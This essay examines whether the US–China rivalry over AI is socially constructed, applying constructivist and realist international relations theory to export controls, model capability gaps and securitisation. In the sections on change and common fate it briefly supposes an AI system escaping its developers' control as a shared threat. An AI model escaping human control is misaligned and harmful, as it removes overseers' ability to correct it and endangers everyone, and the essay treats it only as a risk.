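# Whether rivalry among AI developers and states is socially constructed and can be changed

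## What the question asks

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and so are the companies that develop it. Politicians, executives and journalists usually call this competition a race. In its full form, the race narrative is the claim that the two countries are competing to reach the most advanced AI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over how much such rivalries result from states' circumstances and how much from what states have come to expect of each other. Talks, restraint and a record of honest dealing might reduce the rivalry if expectations sustain it. If it results from power, uncertainty and commercial pressure, it will probably continue even if attitudes change, and governments would do better to manage it than to try to end it.

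### The rivals and where they stand

The rivalry involves two governments and about a dozen companies. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On the Chinese side, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* lists the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is another start-up. The governments do not build the leading models themselves. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that private firms own all the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. An American official who speaks of "our" lead is therefore describing a lead held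 by companies that are also competing with one another.

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months for late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in autumn Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. But Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), estimated that the gap in test scores fell from about 15% early in the year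 to 9% in May and 3% in October. The gap in computing power is much larger. Späth, using 2025 data, puts the US share of the world's AI capacity at roughly three-quarters and China's at 15%.

### Anarchy, the security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the size of the models their companies train, and one of them cheated, the other could protest or retaliate but could not go to a court with the power to stop the cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to American law, and Congress could bind them to the same rule. Anarchy therefore explains much less about the rivalry between these companies than about the rivalry between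 the two states.

In a security dilemma, one side's efforts to make itself safer make the other less safe, though neither wants conflict. Such a dilemma can arise over advanced chips, even from a peaceful motive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. In an essay of September 2026, he argued that American companies can slow only by as much as they lead China, and that democracies should therefore keep their lead as large as possible, to have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". (The quoted words appear in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher of Chinese AI policy.) One way to enlarge a lead is to deny the other side chips, which the United States does through export controls.

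Officials in Beijing cannot verify the motive. They see a stronger state cutting off a supply their industry needs, which would look the same if the aim were to keep China weak permanently. A cautious official will therefore plan for the worse case and build a supply that nobody abroad can cut off. Späth reports that in late 2025 China began requiring its chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity. In May 2026 American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow Washington's export controls. Amodei drafted neither measure and wrote after both, but his reasoning shows how a wish for safety can lead to policies like these.

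The sequence is consistent with a security dilemma but does not prove that there is one. By definition, neither side in a security dilemma wants conflict, and outsiders cannot tell from the measures alone whether that is true here. Some American lawmakers may want permanent superiority, and Chinese planners may have wanted a self-sufficient chip industry anyway; Späth attributes the equipment rule to a wish for technological sovereignty. In either case, the measures would follow from what the two sides want, and better mutual understanding would not stop them.

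The question is more urgent because of the fear that one competitor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. In industries such as cars or steel, a competitor that falls behind can catch up later. Some people expect AI to be different because a model that writes software on its own can help build its successor, so a small lead might keep growing. On this reasoning, a competitor six months behind might never catch up, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", was right to conclude that "every month counts". Späth likewise calls AI "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else.

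The record so far does not fit that expectation well. Späth also describes what he calls a rubber-band dynamic, in which open-source models, free for anyone to download, keep closing the distance to the frontier within months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, now about six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), buying the same specialised data later at a lower price, or picking up techniques that others have already proved. Following therefore removes about half the lead. This may become harder, since Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to frustrate copying, and nobody has yet seen what happens to a lead when AI does most of the research. A decisive strategic advantage from AI is still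 a forecast, so governments that act on it are acting on a belief, though it may be correct.

### What "socially constructed" can mean

A person who calls this rivalry socially constructed may mean that it need not have arisen, that shared beliefs keep it going, or that people could change it now. These are separate claims, but people arguing about AI tend to treat the rivalry's history as if it settled whether the rivalry can be changed.

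Showing that rivalry is socially constructed would not show that it can be changed. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, the standard philosophical treatment of such claims, looked at the many things that scholars had called constructed, from gender to the emotions. These scholars start from the claim that the thing in question, X, is not inevitable, because it was brought about by social events that could have gone otherwise. Very often they add that X is bad and that we would be much better off without it. That is a judgement about whether X ought to go, and it leaves open whether anyone can get rid of it.

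Hacking allows for this gap when he ranks constructionists by their degree of commitment. The mildest only tell the history of X. Next come the ironic, who think X could have been quite different but that we are stuck with it, at least for now. Reformists think we can make X somewhat less bad, unmaskers expose the purposes an idea serves to strip it of authority, and the rebellious and the revolutionary want X gone. Hacking's example of irony is "the economy", an idea that was hard to find on newspaper front pages forty years before he wrote but that people can now hardly do without when they think about industrial life. Another of his examples is anorexia, which flourishes only in some places and periods and so must be in part a product of society, yet no treatment for it works reliably.

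Someone could consistently take the ironic position on AI. They would say that leaders in the 2010s might have made advanced AI a shared scientific project, but that after years of chip controls and data-centre building, no dialogue will bring that chance back.

Something sustained by beliefs can still be hard to change. Paper money works because each person expects others to accept it, and a shopkeeper who loses faith in it affects only his own takings. If the AI rivalry works in the same way, each government presses on because it expects the others to, and a government that dropped that expectation alone would be taking a gamble. Conversely, people can sometimes change things that society did not produce. Nearly everyone becomes long-sighted with age for biological reasons, and reading glasses correct it. Similarly, a reliable method of inspection might still end a rivalry that was bound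 to arise from anarchy.

Hacking also points out that people bother to call X constructed only when X seems inevitable, which is why nobody writes a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve. The AI race does seem inevitable to many. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions as background that the two countries "keep racing". But what seems natural is the idea that data centres and export rules are all moves in a single contest with a finishing line, not the objects themselves, which everyone knows particular people decided on.

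In Hacking's example, women obviously flee because of social events, and a scholar uses "constructed" to describe the classification "woman refugee" and the hearings, forms and officials that give it force. The classification then affects the women, who learn which characteristics they must establish to stay. A company that officials class as a national contender may similarly learn to act like one.

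### Hardware, beliefs and wants

Much of the rivalry does not depend on what anyone thinks. The gaps in chips, electricity and model capability would remain even if every American and Chinese official became well disposed towards the other side tomorrow. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip offers 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at low precision, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin offers 50 petaflops for running models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that cheap power cannot make up for missing high-end chips. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest freely downloadable model on cybersecurity tasks, performs at the level the closed, American-led frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

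A percentage gap is the difference between two test scores, while a lag in months is how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. When scores are close together, a gap of a few points can correspond to a lag of half a year. On LiveBench, the test behind Bloomberg's 3% figure, DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, yet only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Inc. Russia (2026) also reports that in April the American standards institute NIST estimated that an earlier DeepSeek model was about eight months behind.

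Whether people see such figures as a threat, and to what, depends on their beliefs. The Business Times, carrying Bloomberg's story, described the 3% gap as "threatening US tech supremacy". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented the same number as an advance by DeepSeek that a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching. Two news stories are weak evidence, since each outlet writes for its own readers.

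Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning, often pointing to its electricity, talent or data. Much of this evidence is weak, since industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

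Hardware and belief are hard to separate. China is short of advanced chips partly because American officials came to believe that such chips were dangerous in Chinese hands. A belief held for long enough produces factories, shortages and budgets that remain for some time after people stop holding it.

Much of the dispute depends on one more distinction, between what an actor believes about others and what it wants, which political scientists call its interests. Imagine two American officials who both support export controls and oppose any slowdown in AI. One wants the country to be safe and believes that China would use a pause to overtake it. The other wants the country to lead, whatever China does. They vote the same way and could give the same speeches. Their positions would differ only if good evidence emerged that China would slow down too. The first official could then support a pause,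 while the second would see a chance to pull further ahead. Observers in Beijing, who see only the votes and speeches, will struggle to tell which kind of official they are dealing with.

Most current arguments against the race narrative challenge beliefs. ChinaTalk's article argues that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than people suppose. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. A reader can accept all of this and still want America ahead, and the argument is made for such a reader. Qian does ask how large a lead the United States ought to want, but spends most of the essay correcting mistakes about China. Changing the desire for a lead, so that officials in Washington minded a capable China no more than they mind a capable France,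 would probably require changing identity, which is an actor's understanding of who it is in relation to another, whether rival, partner or enemy.

People take four views of the rivalry on these points. Constructivists, such as the political scientist Alexander Wendt, the best known of them, hold that identities and interests form through interaction, so further interaction could undo the rivalry. Realists reply that the rivalry follows from anarchy, the distribution of power and uncertainty about intentions, whatever the two sides think of each other. Rationalists hold that interests stay the same, but that signals and verification can change what each side believes about the other, and therefore how it acts. Others focus on domestic interests, meaning the companies, officials and agencies in each country that gain from the rivalry and promote the belief in it.

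## The constructivist view: rivalry grows out of interaction

In *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) argued that states created the self-help system, in which each must protect itself, by how they treated one another. Realists hold that this system, with its suspicion, arming and competition for power, follows from anarchy, the lack of a common government. Wendt agreed that states live in such a system but thought anarchy only left them free to create it. If he is right, different dealings between the United States and China could have produced a different relationship over AI, and perhaps still could.

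### A meeting between strangers

Wendt's main target was Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of modern realism. Waltz described the structure of world politics mainly in terms of anarchy and the distribution of power. These alone are not enough to predict whether two states are friends or enemies, whether they accept each other's borders, or whether either wants more than it has. Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbours of the United States, yet American military power has a different meaning for each. A theorist who derives arms races from anarchy has therefore added an assumption about what states want and expect. Wendt set out to explain where those wants and expectations come from.

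He asks the reader to imagine two actors, "ego" and "alter", who meet for the first time. Both want to survive and have some means of fighting, but neither has a built-in desire for power or conquest. Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, laying down its arms or brandishing them. Alter doesn't know the reason for the gesture and has to guess, partly from what it looks like and partly from what alter would have meant by it. Alter then responds, and ego has to interpret the response.

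After one exchange, each side has a tentative expectation of the other. Further exchanges confirm some expectations and weaken others, and with enough repetition those that last become a settled idea of who the other is. The exchanges also shape each side's idea of itself, because actors learn who they are partly from how others treat them. An actor that others have treated as a threat for years will come to see itself as their adversary and may count their losses as its gains, so the exchanges change what it wants as well as what it believes.

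Wendt rejects the realist argument that alter should assume the worst from the start because a mistake could be fatal. He replies that fatal mistakes are possible inside a country too, and that society would be impossible if people acted only on the worst possibility. People act on probabilities, and alter has no basis for estimating them before the first gesture. Wendt gives the example of contact with aliens. If they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If a single ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would stay alert, but it would be foolish to open fire because they might make an enemy of something very dangerous.

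The thought experiment shows that rivalry does not follow logically from anarchy. It shows less about real states, because Wendt deliberately leaves out human nature and domestic politics and admits that his comparison of states with persons is only suggestive. Jonathan Mercer argues from psychological research that people favour their own group almost automatically, which would make states selfish before they had any contact with each other. American and Chinese officials also had decades of dealings behind them before they dealt with each other over AI, and they interpreted each other's first moves in light of that history.

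Wendt takes one realist argument more seriously than the appeal to worst cases. If a single state turns aggressive, for whatever reason, the others must arm or suffer, because anarchy offers them no protection. In his words, "one predator will best a hundred pacifists". He accepts this but adds that the damage depends on when the aggressor appears. States that already treat each other's safety as a shared concern will resist it together, but states that deeply distrust each other will struggle to form an alliance and may fall out once the danger has passed.

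The origin of the aggression also matters. A state that became aggressive because others had victimised it may respond to reassurance, while one driven purely by its domestic politics will not. Many American arguments about AI treat China as a predator. An official who believes that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to dominate others, however the United States behaved, is claiming that the ambition comes from within China. A constructivist cannot dismiss that claim on theoretical grounds, and has to test it by comparing what Chinese leaders wanted before and after the American measures.

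### Five hundred British warheads and five North Korean ones

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt observed that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. He attributes the difference to the shared understandings between the countries, which give the weapons their meaning. He allows that material facts sometimes leave no room for interpretation, as when a hotel is on fire, but he expects such cases to be rare.

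For an AI equivalent, suppose companies in Paris and Hangzhou release models on the same day. The models have identical scores, slightly above any American model's, and are equally good at finding weaknesses in software. American executives would worry about losing customers to either company. Officials in Washington, however, would probably treat the French model as a trade issue and the Chinese one as a national defence issue. Likewise, an American model would raise different fears in Beijing than an equally good one from a friendly country.

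The comparison works less well for AI than for warheads. A warhead matters mainly because its owner might use it, so the threat depends almost entirely on who owns it. A model that anyone can download may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers whether it came from Paris or Hangzhou, and American officials would have reason to worry in either case. Fear of misuse therefore depends much less on which country leads than fear of domination does.

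The British example shows that capability alone does not determine threat, which many realists would accept, but not that a history of friendly dealings created the trust. Britain might seem safe because it is a democracy, because it is much weaker than the United States, or because the two countries needed each other against the Soviet Union.

### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt distinguishes three "cultures of anarchy", which he names after the philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Kant. He uses "culture" to mean the ideas that states share, which need not be friendly. For example, two enemies share a culture if they both know how to threaten, surrender and make war.

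In a Hobbesian culture, states see each other as enemies who do not recognise each other's right to exist as free actors and will observe no limits in using violence. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals, who may fight over territory or influence but accept each other's right to life and liberty. In a Kantian culture, they are friends, who settle disputes without violence and help each other against outside threats. A government that faces an enemy plans for the worst, watches relative strength above all, and is unlikely to return a conciliatory move. If it faces a rival instead, it can think about the long term and accept a deal from which the other side gains more.

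Wendt thinks most of the modern world has been Lockean for several centuries. His best evidence comes from the sociologist David Strang, who found that since 1415, states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived much more often than unrecognised states. Singapore and Monaco are relatively weaker than the Aztec and Inca empires were, yet they flourish. Wendt concludes that strong states let them survive. Part of the difference may be that conquest is less worthwhile than it used to be, but he can reply that governments seldom even consider annexing a helpless neighbour, which would be odd if they held back only because conquest wasn't worthwhile.

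By these definitions the United States and China are rivals. Each recognises the other as a sovereign state, and they trade on a huge scale. The race narrative in its full form puts this relationship at risk, because if the winner gains lasting dominance, the loser keeps its freedom only as long as the winner allows it. An official who believes this still has to judge whether the other side would use such power, and that judgement depends partly on the identity the official ascribes to the other side. Few Americans would expect Britain to subjugate them if it built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Those who expect it of China have come to see China as an enemy rather than a rival, and the usual policies towards an enemy then seem like common sense to them.

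Realists object that no government can be sure of another's intentions, now or in future, and this is Dale Copeland's central criticism of Wendt. Wendt answers that no knowledge is certain, and that doubt justifies assuming the worst only if it is large enough. Norway and Sweden would be crazy to treat each other as enemies. His answer works for this easy case, but American and Chinese officials have much more reason to doubt each other, and they are also unsure what AI will be able to do.

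States may also follow the rules of a culture for different reasons, which Wendt ranks as three degrees of internalisation. They may comply because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it right. The same ranking can apply to people who support an AI race. One official might gladly stop if the other country stopped pressuring theirs, another might support the race because it brings investment and votes, and a third might believe that leading the world in technology is part of the country's identity.

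All three may vote for the same budget, but only the third has acquired a new interest from the rivalry. The other two behave differently because of it, but their basic wants have not changed. How deeply states internalise a rivalry is also separate from how hostile it is. States can deeply internalise a limited rivalry, or fight without limits only because each believes the other has left it no choice.

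### How AI became a security matter

Particular people within a government interpret gestures and then have to persuade others. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker presents something that an audience values, such as the nation, as facing a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that would normally be unacceptable. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The danger may be real or imaginary. Even with pandemics and invasions, which do kill people, officials have to convince others that a given case warrants emergency powers.

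This test is stricter than it may seem. The American government's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance". *America's AI dominance race*, an alarmed commentary from the Turkish think tank SETA, quotes that line. But the line alone does not meet the test, because a country can fail to achieve dominance and still survive. It becomes securitisation when a speaker adds that defeat would be fatal and that the usual objections, such as those from exporters or safety regulators, must therefore be set aside.

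Several scholars have applied the theory to AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 speech acts from the United States to find out why people frame AI as a security issue and how this affects policy. A sample of that size can show how speakers justify exceptional treatment, but it is weak evidence of how many listeners they convinced. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He thinks these audiences are receptive because of China's historical anxieties about technology and the leadership's concern for its own survival.

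Zeng argues that Chinese talk about AI and security is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, which complicates the story of ego and alter. The central government needs provinces and companies to invest, and a foreign threat helps to persuade them. Americans who read the same speeches may take them as signs of hostile intent and respond, so that words meant for a provincial governor add to the rivalry between states. The same can happen in the other direction when an American senator speaks to voters at home.

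The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an example of an unintended gesture. OpenAI was releasing a product to the public, not sending Beijing a message. But Zeng (2025) shows in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that its success made people in China anxious about losing ground in technological and strategic competition and about threats to the country's ideology and political system. The government responded with measures to regulate generative AI and keep order at home.

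This follows the sequence Wendt describes of action, interpretation and response, but the fears involved fit his account less well. Fear of what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens comes from the way China is governed, and it would probably exist even if Washington had always been friendly. Only the worry about falling behind in a strategic competition depends on having a competitor.

Accounts of the rivalry can also leave out most of the world. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, criticise the narrative's binary framing and ask for more research on how third countries, including those in the global South, develop AI. Their criticism also applies to Wendt's thought experiment, which has only two actors. Governments that buy models from both sides have reasons to resist being treated as something for the two sides to win, and refusing to choose between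 them would be another kind of gesture.

### Why a constructed rivalry can last

Wendt says plainly that a socially constructed system may be very hard to change, though people sometimes cite him as if he had shown that states could end their rivalries by thinking differently. In 1992 he gave two reasons why change might be so hard.

One reason rivalry is hard to change is that each state faces the system as a given. Self-help systems reward competition and punish generosity, so a state that behaves differently on its own may lose. If the United States lifted its chip controls and China kept building a separate supply chain, the American officials responsible would have lost an advantage and would look naive. Their successors would probably restore the controls. Whether change is possible depends on how much room the competition leaves for such experiments, and people who believe every month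 counts will see very little room for them.

The other reason is that actors become attached to their roles. A familiar role reduces uncertainty, and leaders have made promises to voters and allies based on it. Wendt suggested that the United States would defend its identity as leader of anticommunist crusades more stubbornly than its identity as promoter of human rights. Similarly, a president who has promised to win an AI race will find it awkward to deny that the race existed. If the proposed MATCH Act became law and allied companies gave up Chinese customers to comply, allied governments would also want to know why their companies had made that sacrifice.

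By 1999 Wendt had a further reason, which is that enemies can come to need each other when rivalry is internalised to the deepest degree. Armed forces and their suppliers may profit from an arms race, and leaders may use a foreign danger to hold a nation together. The political scientist David Campbell argues that American leaders have periodically exaggerated threats for this purpose, and Wendt notes that some observers blame the loss of the Soviet enemy for the drift in American foreign policy after the Cold War.

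Contrary to the two schools' usual reputations, he argues that realists, who think shared ideas matter little, should expect a culture of hostility to change easily once circumstances change. Constructivists should expect it to resist change, because ideas that have become part of an actor's identity are the hardest to dislodge.

On Wendt's account, persuading officials to stop saying "race" would achieve little, because rivalries are kept going by practices, which here include export controls, secret research and procurement rules. Leaders can try to change these practices deliberately, as he thought Mikhail Gorbachev was doing in the Soviet Union. To do so, they need a new situation that their state's old role cannot handle, and they must expect to gain at least as much as they lose by abandoning that role. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might create such a situation.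 The losses would still depend on how the other side responded, since a conciliatory step leaves a state worse off if the other side does not reciprocate.

### Four conditions for change

Wendt names four factors that can move states from one culture to another: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint. He treats the first three as leading states to see themselves as a group. Self-restraint makes this safe, because a state that fears exploitation will not identify with the others however much they have in common. Wendt was largely explaining how Western states became friends. A more modest aim for the United States and China would be to remain rivals and avoid becoming enemies, but the same factors are relevant.

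**Interdependence** means that each side's results depend on what the other does. In AI it is lopsided, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips and on what they learn from American models, while American developers depend less on China. Both governments are trying to reduce this dependence. Wendt warned in 1992 that interdependence brings vulnerability, and that it becomes a source of conflict when one side exploits the other's vulnerability. Chinese officials see the chip controls as this kind of exploitation. So the condition holds, but at present it intensifies the rivalry more than it eases it.

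Two states have a **common fate** when something would help or harm them both, whichever of them caused it. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten both, as would a terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen. Whether AI gives states a common fate therefore depends on a forecast of who, if anyone, will control it. People who expect advanced AI to escape everyone's control think Americans and Chinese share a fate, while those who expect the winner of the race to control it, and through it the loser, think their fates are opposed. Many officials partly believe both, and the second belief gives them more to do in the short run. Wendt's point about timing is discouraging here, because if a serious AI accident came after years of mistrust, each government might well suspect the other of causing or exploiting it, and they would lose time needed for a joint response.

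**Homogeneity** means that the parties are similar kinds of actors and govern themselves in similar ways. In both countries, private companies build the leading AI models by similar methods, and governments treat the technology as strategic. But their political systems differ, and people in the debate care most about that difference. Dario Amodei, for example, treats the type of government as the reason for the rivalry when he argues that democracies should keep the largest possible lead.

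Governments may use the same words about AI but mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares how the United States, the European Union and China turn AI into a security matter. All three speak of safety, risk and accountability, yet their regulatory frameworks differ so much that Guo and Zhang call them mutually unintelligible. They do not think geopolitical rivalry alone explains this, and argue that each jurisdiction's institutions have made AI into a different kind of object to govern. An agreement on "AI safety" could then fail because two sides acting in good faith had agreed to different things. However, Guo and Zhang studied language, and engineers on both sides may understand each other better than the regulators' documents suggest. On the whole, this condition does not hold.

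**Self-restraint** is the factor most clearly missing. The two countries restrain themselves in their general relations, since neither tries to conquer the other. In AI, however, the proposed MATCH Act and China's rule on domestic chipmaking equipment are moves away from restraint. Each may be a reasonable precaution, but neither gives the other side evidence that its weaknesses won't be exploited. Without such evidence, the pressure from a common danger will have trouble taking effect.

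Time is another difficulty. Wendt describes cooperation as building shared interests slowly and incrementally, and his example, Western Europe, had taken four decades. Anyone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years cannot wait that long. They would have to hope for a deliberate change of course or a frightening event, or rely on agreements that work between parties who still distrust each other.

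### What would count against the view

A critic may complain that a constructivist can explain any outcome. If the rivalry softens, the constructivist can say that interaction has changed the two sides, and if it persists, that they have internalised it deeply. The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi, who re-examined Wendt's argument much as scientists try to replicate an experiment, treats it as typical of a wider problem in international relations theory. The complaint is fair if a constructivist offers only the slogan that anarchy is what states make of it. Wendt himself insists that conflict is no more evidence for realism than cooperation is for constructivism, so the fact that the United States and China compete cannot show which view is right.

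Wendt says that only evidence can settle how much interaction between states shapes their interests, compared with domestic causes, and how easily those interests change afterwards. If domestic causes matter much more, or if interests change so slowly that they might as well be fixed, he grants that it may be better to take interests as given.

If the constructivist view is right, American and Chinese aims for AI should respond to what the other country does. A study of the past decade would count heavily against the view if it found that each country's aims had followed its own elections, leadership changes and company lobbying, and had hardly moved when the other country became more hostile or more accommodating. It would also count against the view if Chinese leaders had decided to overtake the United States, and Americans had decided to stay ahead, before either country had done anything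 in AI that the other could take as a threat. A constructivist could still point to older quarrels, but would then be attributing the AI rivalry to a general hostility that dealings over AI had done little to create.

On the constructivist view, alarm should also depend on who holds a capability, not only on how great it is. If Washington answered a lead by the imaginary Paris model with the same restrictions it applies to China, identity would not explain its response. Washington tends to overrate China's position in AI, which is weak evidence for the constructivist view because it suggests that the alarm does not come from test scores alone. But the alarmed people may simply be badly informed, in which case better information would calm them without any change of identity.

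The hardest test of the constructivist view is whether cooperation continues after it stops benefiting everyone involved. If interests stay fixed, two governments that have restrained their AI programmes for mutual benefit will abandon the arrangement once one of them can gain by leaving. If restraint has changed what they want, they should keep to it for at least some time despite that gain. In 1992 Wendt applied this reasoning to Western Europe, where he thought decades of cooperation might have created a common identity strong enough to survive the end of the Soviet threat. NATO and the European Union did survive it, but American protection and the gains from trade may explain that equally well. The United States and China have no comparable record of restraint in AI, so nobody can yet say whether they would keep cooperating after it stopped benefiting them.

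## The realist view: rivalry follows from power and uncertainty

Realists expect the United States and China to compete over AI even if the two governments come to think well of each other. No higher authority protects either of them, and neither can be sure what the other intends now, let alone in ten years. On this view, friendlier relations could make the competition calmer, but both sides would still have a reason to want the stronger position.

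### How states that want only to survive come to compete

Kenneth Waltz, Wendt's main target, gave this argument its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He took his model from economics. Firms differ in their owners, histories and values, but a firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, and the survivors come to behave alike. No firm has to be unusually greedy for this to happen. States under anarchy face a similar pressure, because others may conquer or bully a state that neglects its defence. Governments therefore copy the methods of successful rivals and try to stop any one state from becoming too strong. Waltz thought this explained why states with very different beliefs and forms of government have so often acted similarly.

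The same pressure limits cooperation. Two states may both gain from a deal, but each has to ask which will gain more, since the other could turn extra wealth into military strength. Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, noted that many American officials already worried that China would use its place in world economic institutions to gain power relative to the United States. Similarly, Nvidia and its Chinese customers would both profit from unrestricted chip trade, but an American official who fears how China will use the chips may prefer that neither profits. But governments do not always reason this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

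John Mearsheimer, another American realist, made the premises explicit. He assumed that there is no authority above states, that great powers have some means of attacking one another, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want to survive, and that they act rationally.

None of these assumptions makes any state aggressive. But a rational government that wants to survive cannot rule out an attack by a neighbour that could hurt it. It has nobody to call for help, so it relies on its own strength, and it is safest when it is much stronger than anyone else. The neighbour reasons in the same way, so both seek power, though neither wants it for its own sake. Two states would avoid this outcome if they could be certain of each other's intentions, or if neither had the means to attack.

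In a 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt wrote that he shared all five assumptions, but he disputed what follows from them. So they differed mainly over how large the uncertainty is and whether anything can reduce it.

Realists disagree about how much power a state should seek. According to Copeland, offensive realists such as Mearsheimer worry most about what other states may become, so they expect governments to take every chance to gain power as a hedge. Defensive realists worry more about misread motives. They point out that hard-line policies can provoke others to arm, and that moderate policies are usually safer unless military conditions favour whoever strikes first. In Washington, an offensive realist would probably want to widen the American lead in chips for as long as possible, while a defensive realist would ask what China would build in response. Both would attribute the rivalry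 to circumstances, but they could still disagree about export controls.

### Copeland's objection and Wendt's answer

In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, a review of Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics*, Copeland (2000) accepted that realism would suffer "a crushing blow" if Wendt was right. But he thought Wendt had not dealt adequately with how little states know about each other's intentions.

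Part of the difficulty is that a good record can mislead, because a hostile state that is waiting until it is stronger will keep its promises just as a peaceful one will. Shared principles do not solve this, because an aggressor can use them to disguise its aims. In his later article, Copeland gives the example of Hitler, who in 1938 justified taking Austria and the Sudetenland by appealing to the right of ethnic groups to govern themselves.

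Future intentions are even harder to judge than present ones. Even if two states correctly judge each other to be peaceful today, either may change after a revolution or a change of leader, or because it has become more powerful. Schattevoet (2023), in *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, adds that constructivism makes this worry worse, because if identities are fluid, domestic politics can turn a friendly state hostile without any provocation from abroad.

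In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Bush administration withdrew from it in 2002. Even if Soviet officials had judged President Nixon's intentions perfectly, they could not have known what a president would want thirty years later. A Chinese planner who receives an American promise on AI today has the same problem on a shorter timescale. A chip industry takes many years to build, so the planner has to decide now whether China will need one under a future American president. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, a later realist article, argues more generally that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions.

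Wendt's answer, that doubt justifies assuming the worst only when it is large enough, is correct but incomplete. No government could prepare fully for everything that might happen, but a sensible one considers how much it could lose as well as how likely the loss is.

Suppose a government can fully protect itself against an attack by giving up 10 units of whatever it values. If it would lose 100 units in the attack, protection is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds 10%. If it would lose 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. From Norway's point of view, the chance of a Swedish attack is below even 0.1%. But few American officials would put the chance that China would abuse a decisive strategic advantage that low, and Chinese officials probably feel the same about the United States. So Wendt has a good reply to the claim that uncertainty always produces rivalry, but a weaker reply to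 the claim that it produces rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

However, the calculation holds the danger fixed, even though spending on protection may alarm the other side and make an attack more likely. It also requires knowing the size of the loss, and nobody knows whether a decisive strategic advantage from AI is possible.

### Bias between groups that have never quarrelled

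In *Anarchy and Identity* (1995), Jonathan Mercer argued against Wendt that people favour their own group before any contact with another. His main evidence came from experiments that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran on schoolboys in Bristol around 1970.

In the first experiment, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers then told each boy that he belonged to a group of high guessers or a group of low guessers, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy sat alone and divided points, worth small sums of money, between pairs of other boys. He knew the others only by code number and group, and he could not award anything to himself. The boys mostly divided the points fairly between two members of the same group, but when the recipients came from different groups, most boys gave more to the member of their own.

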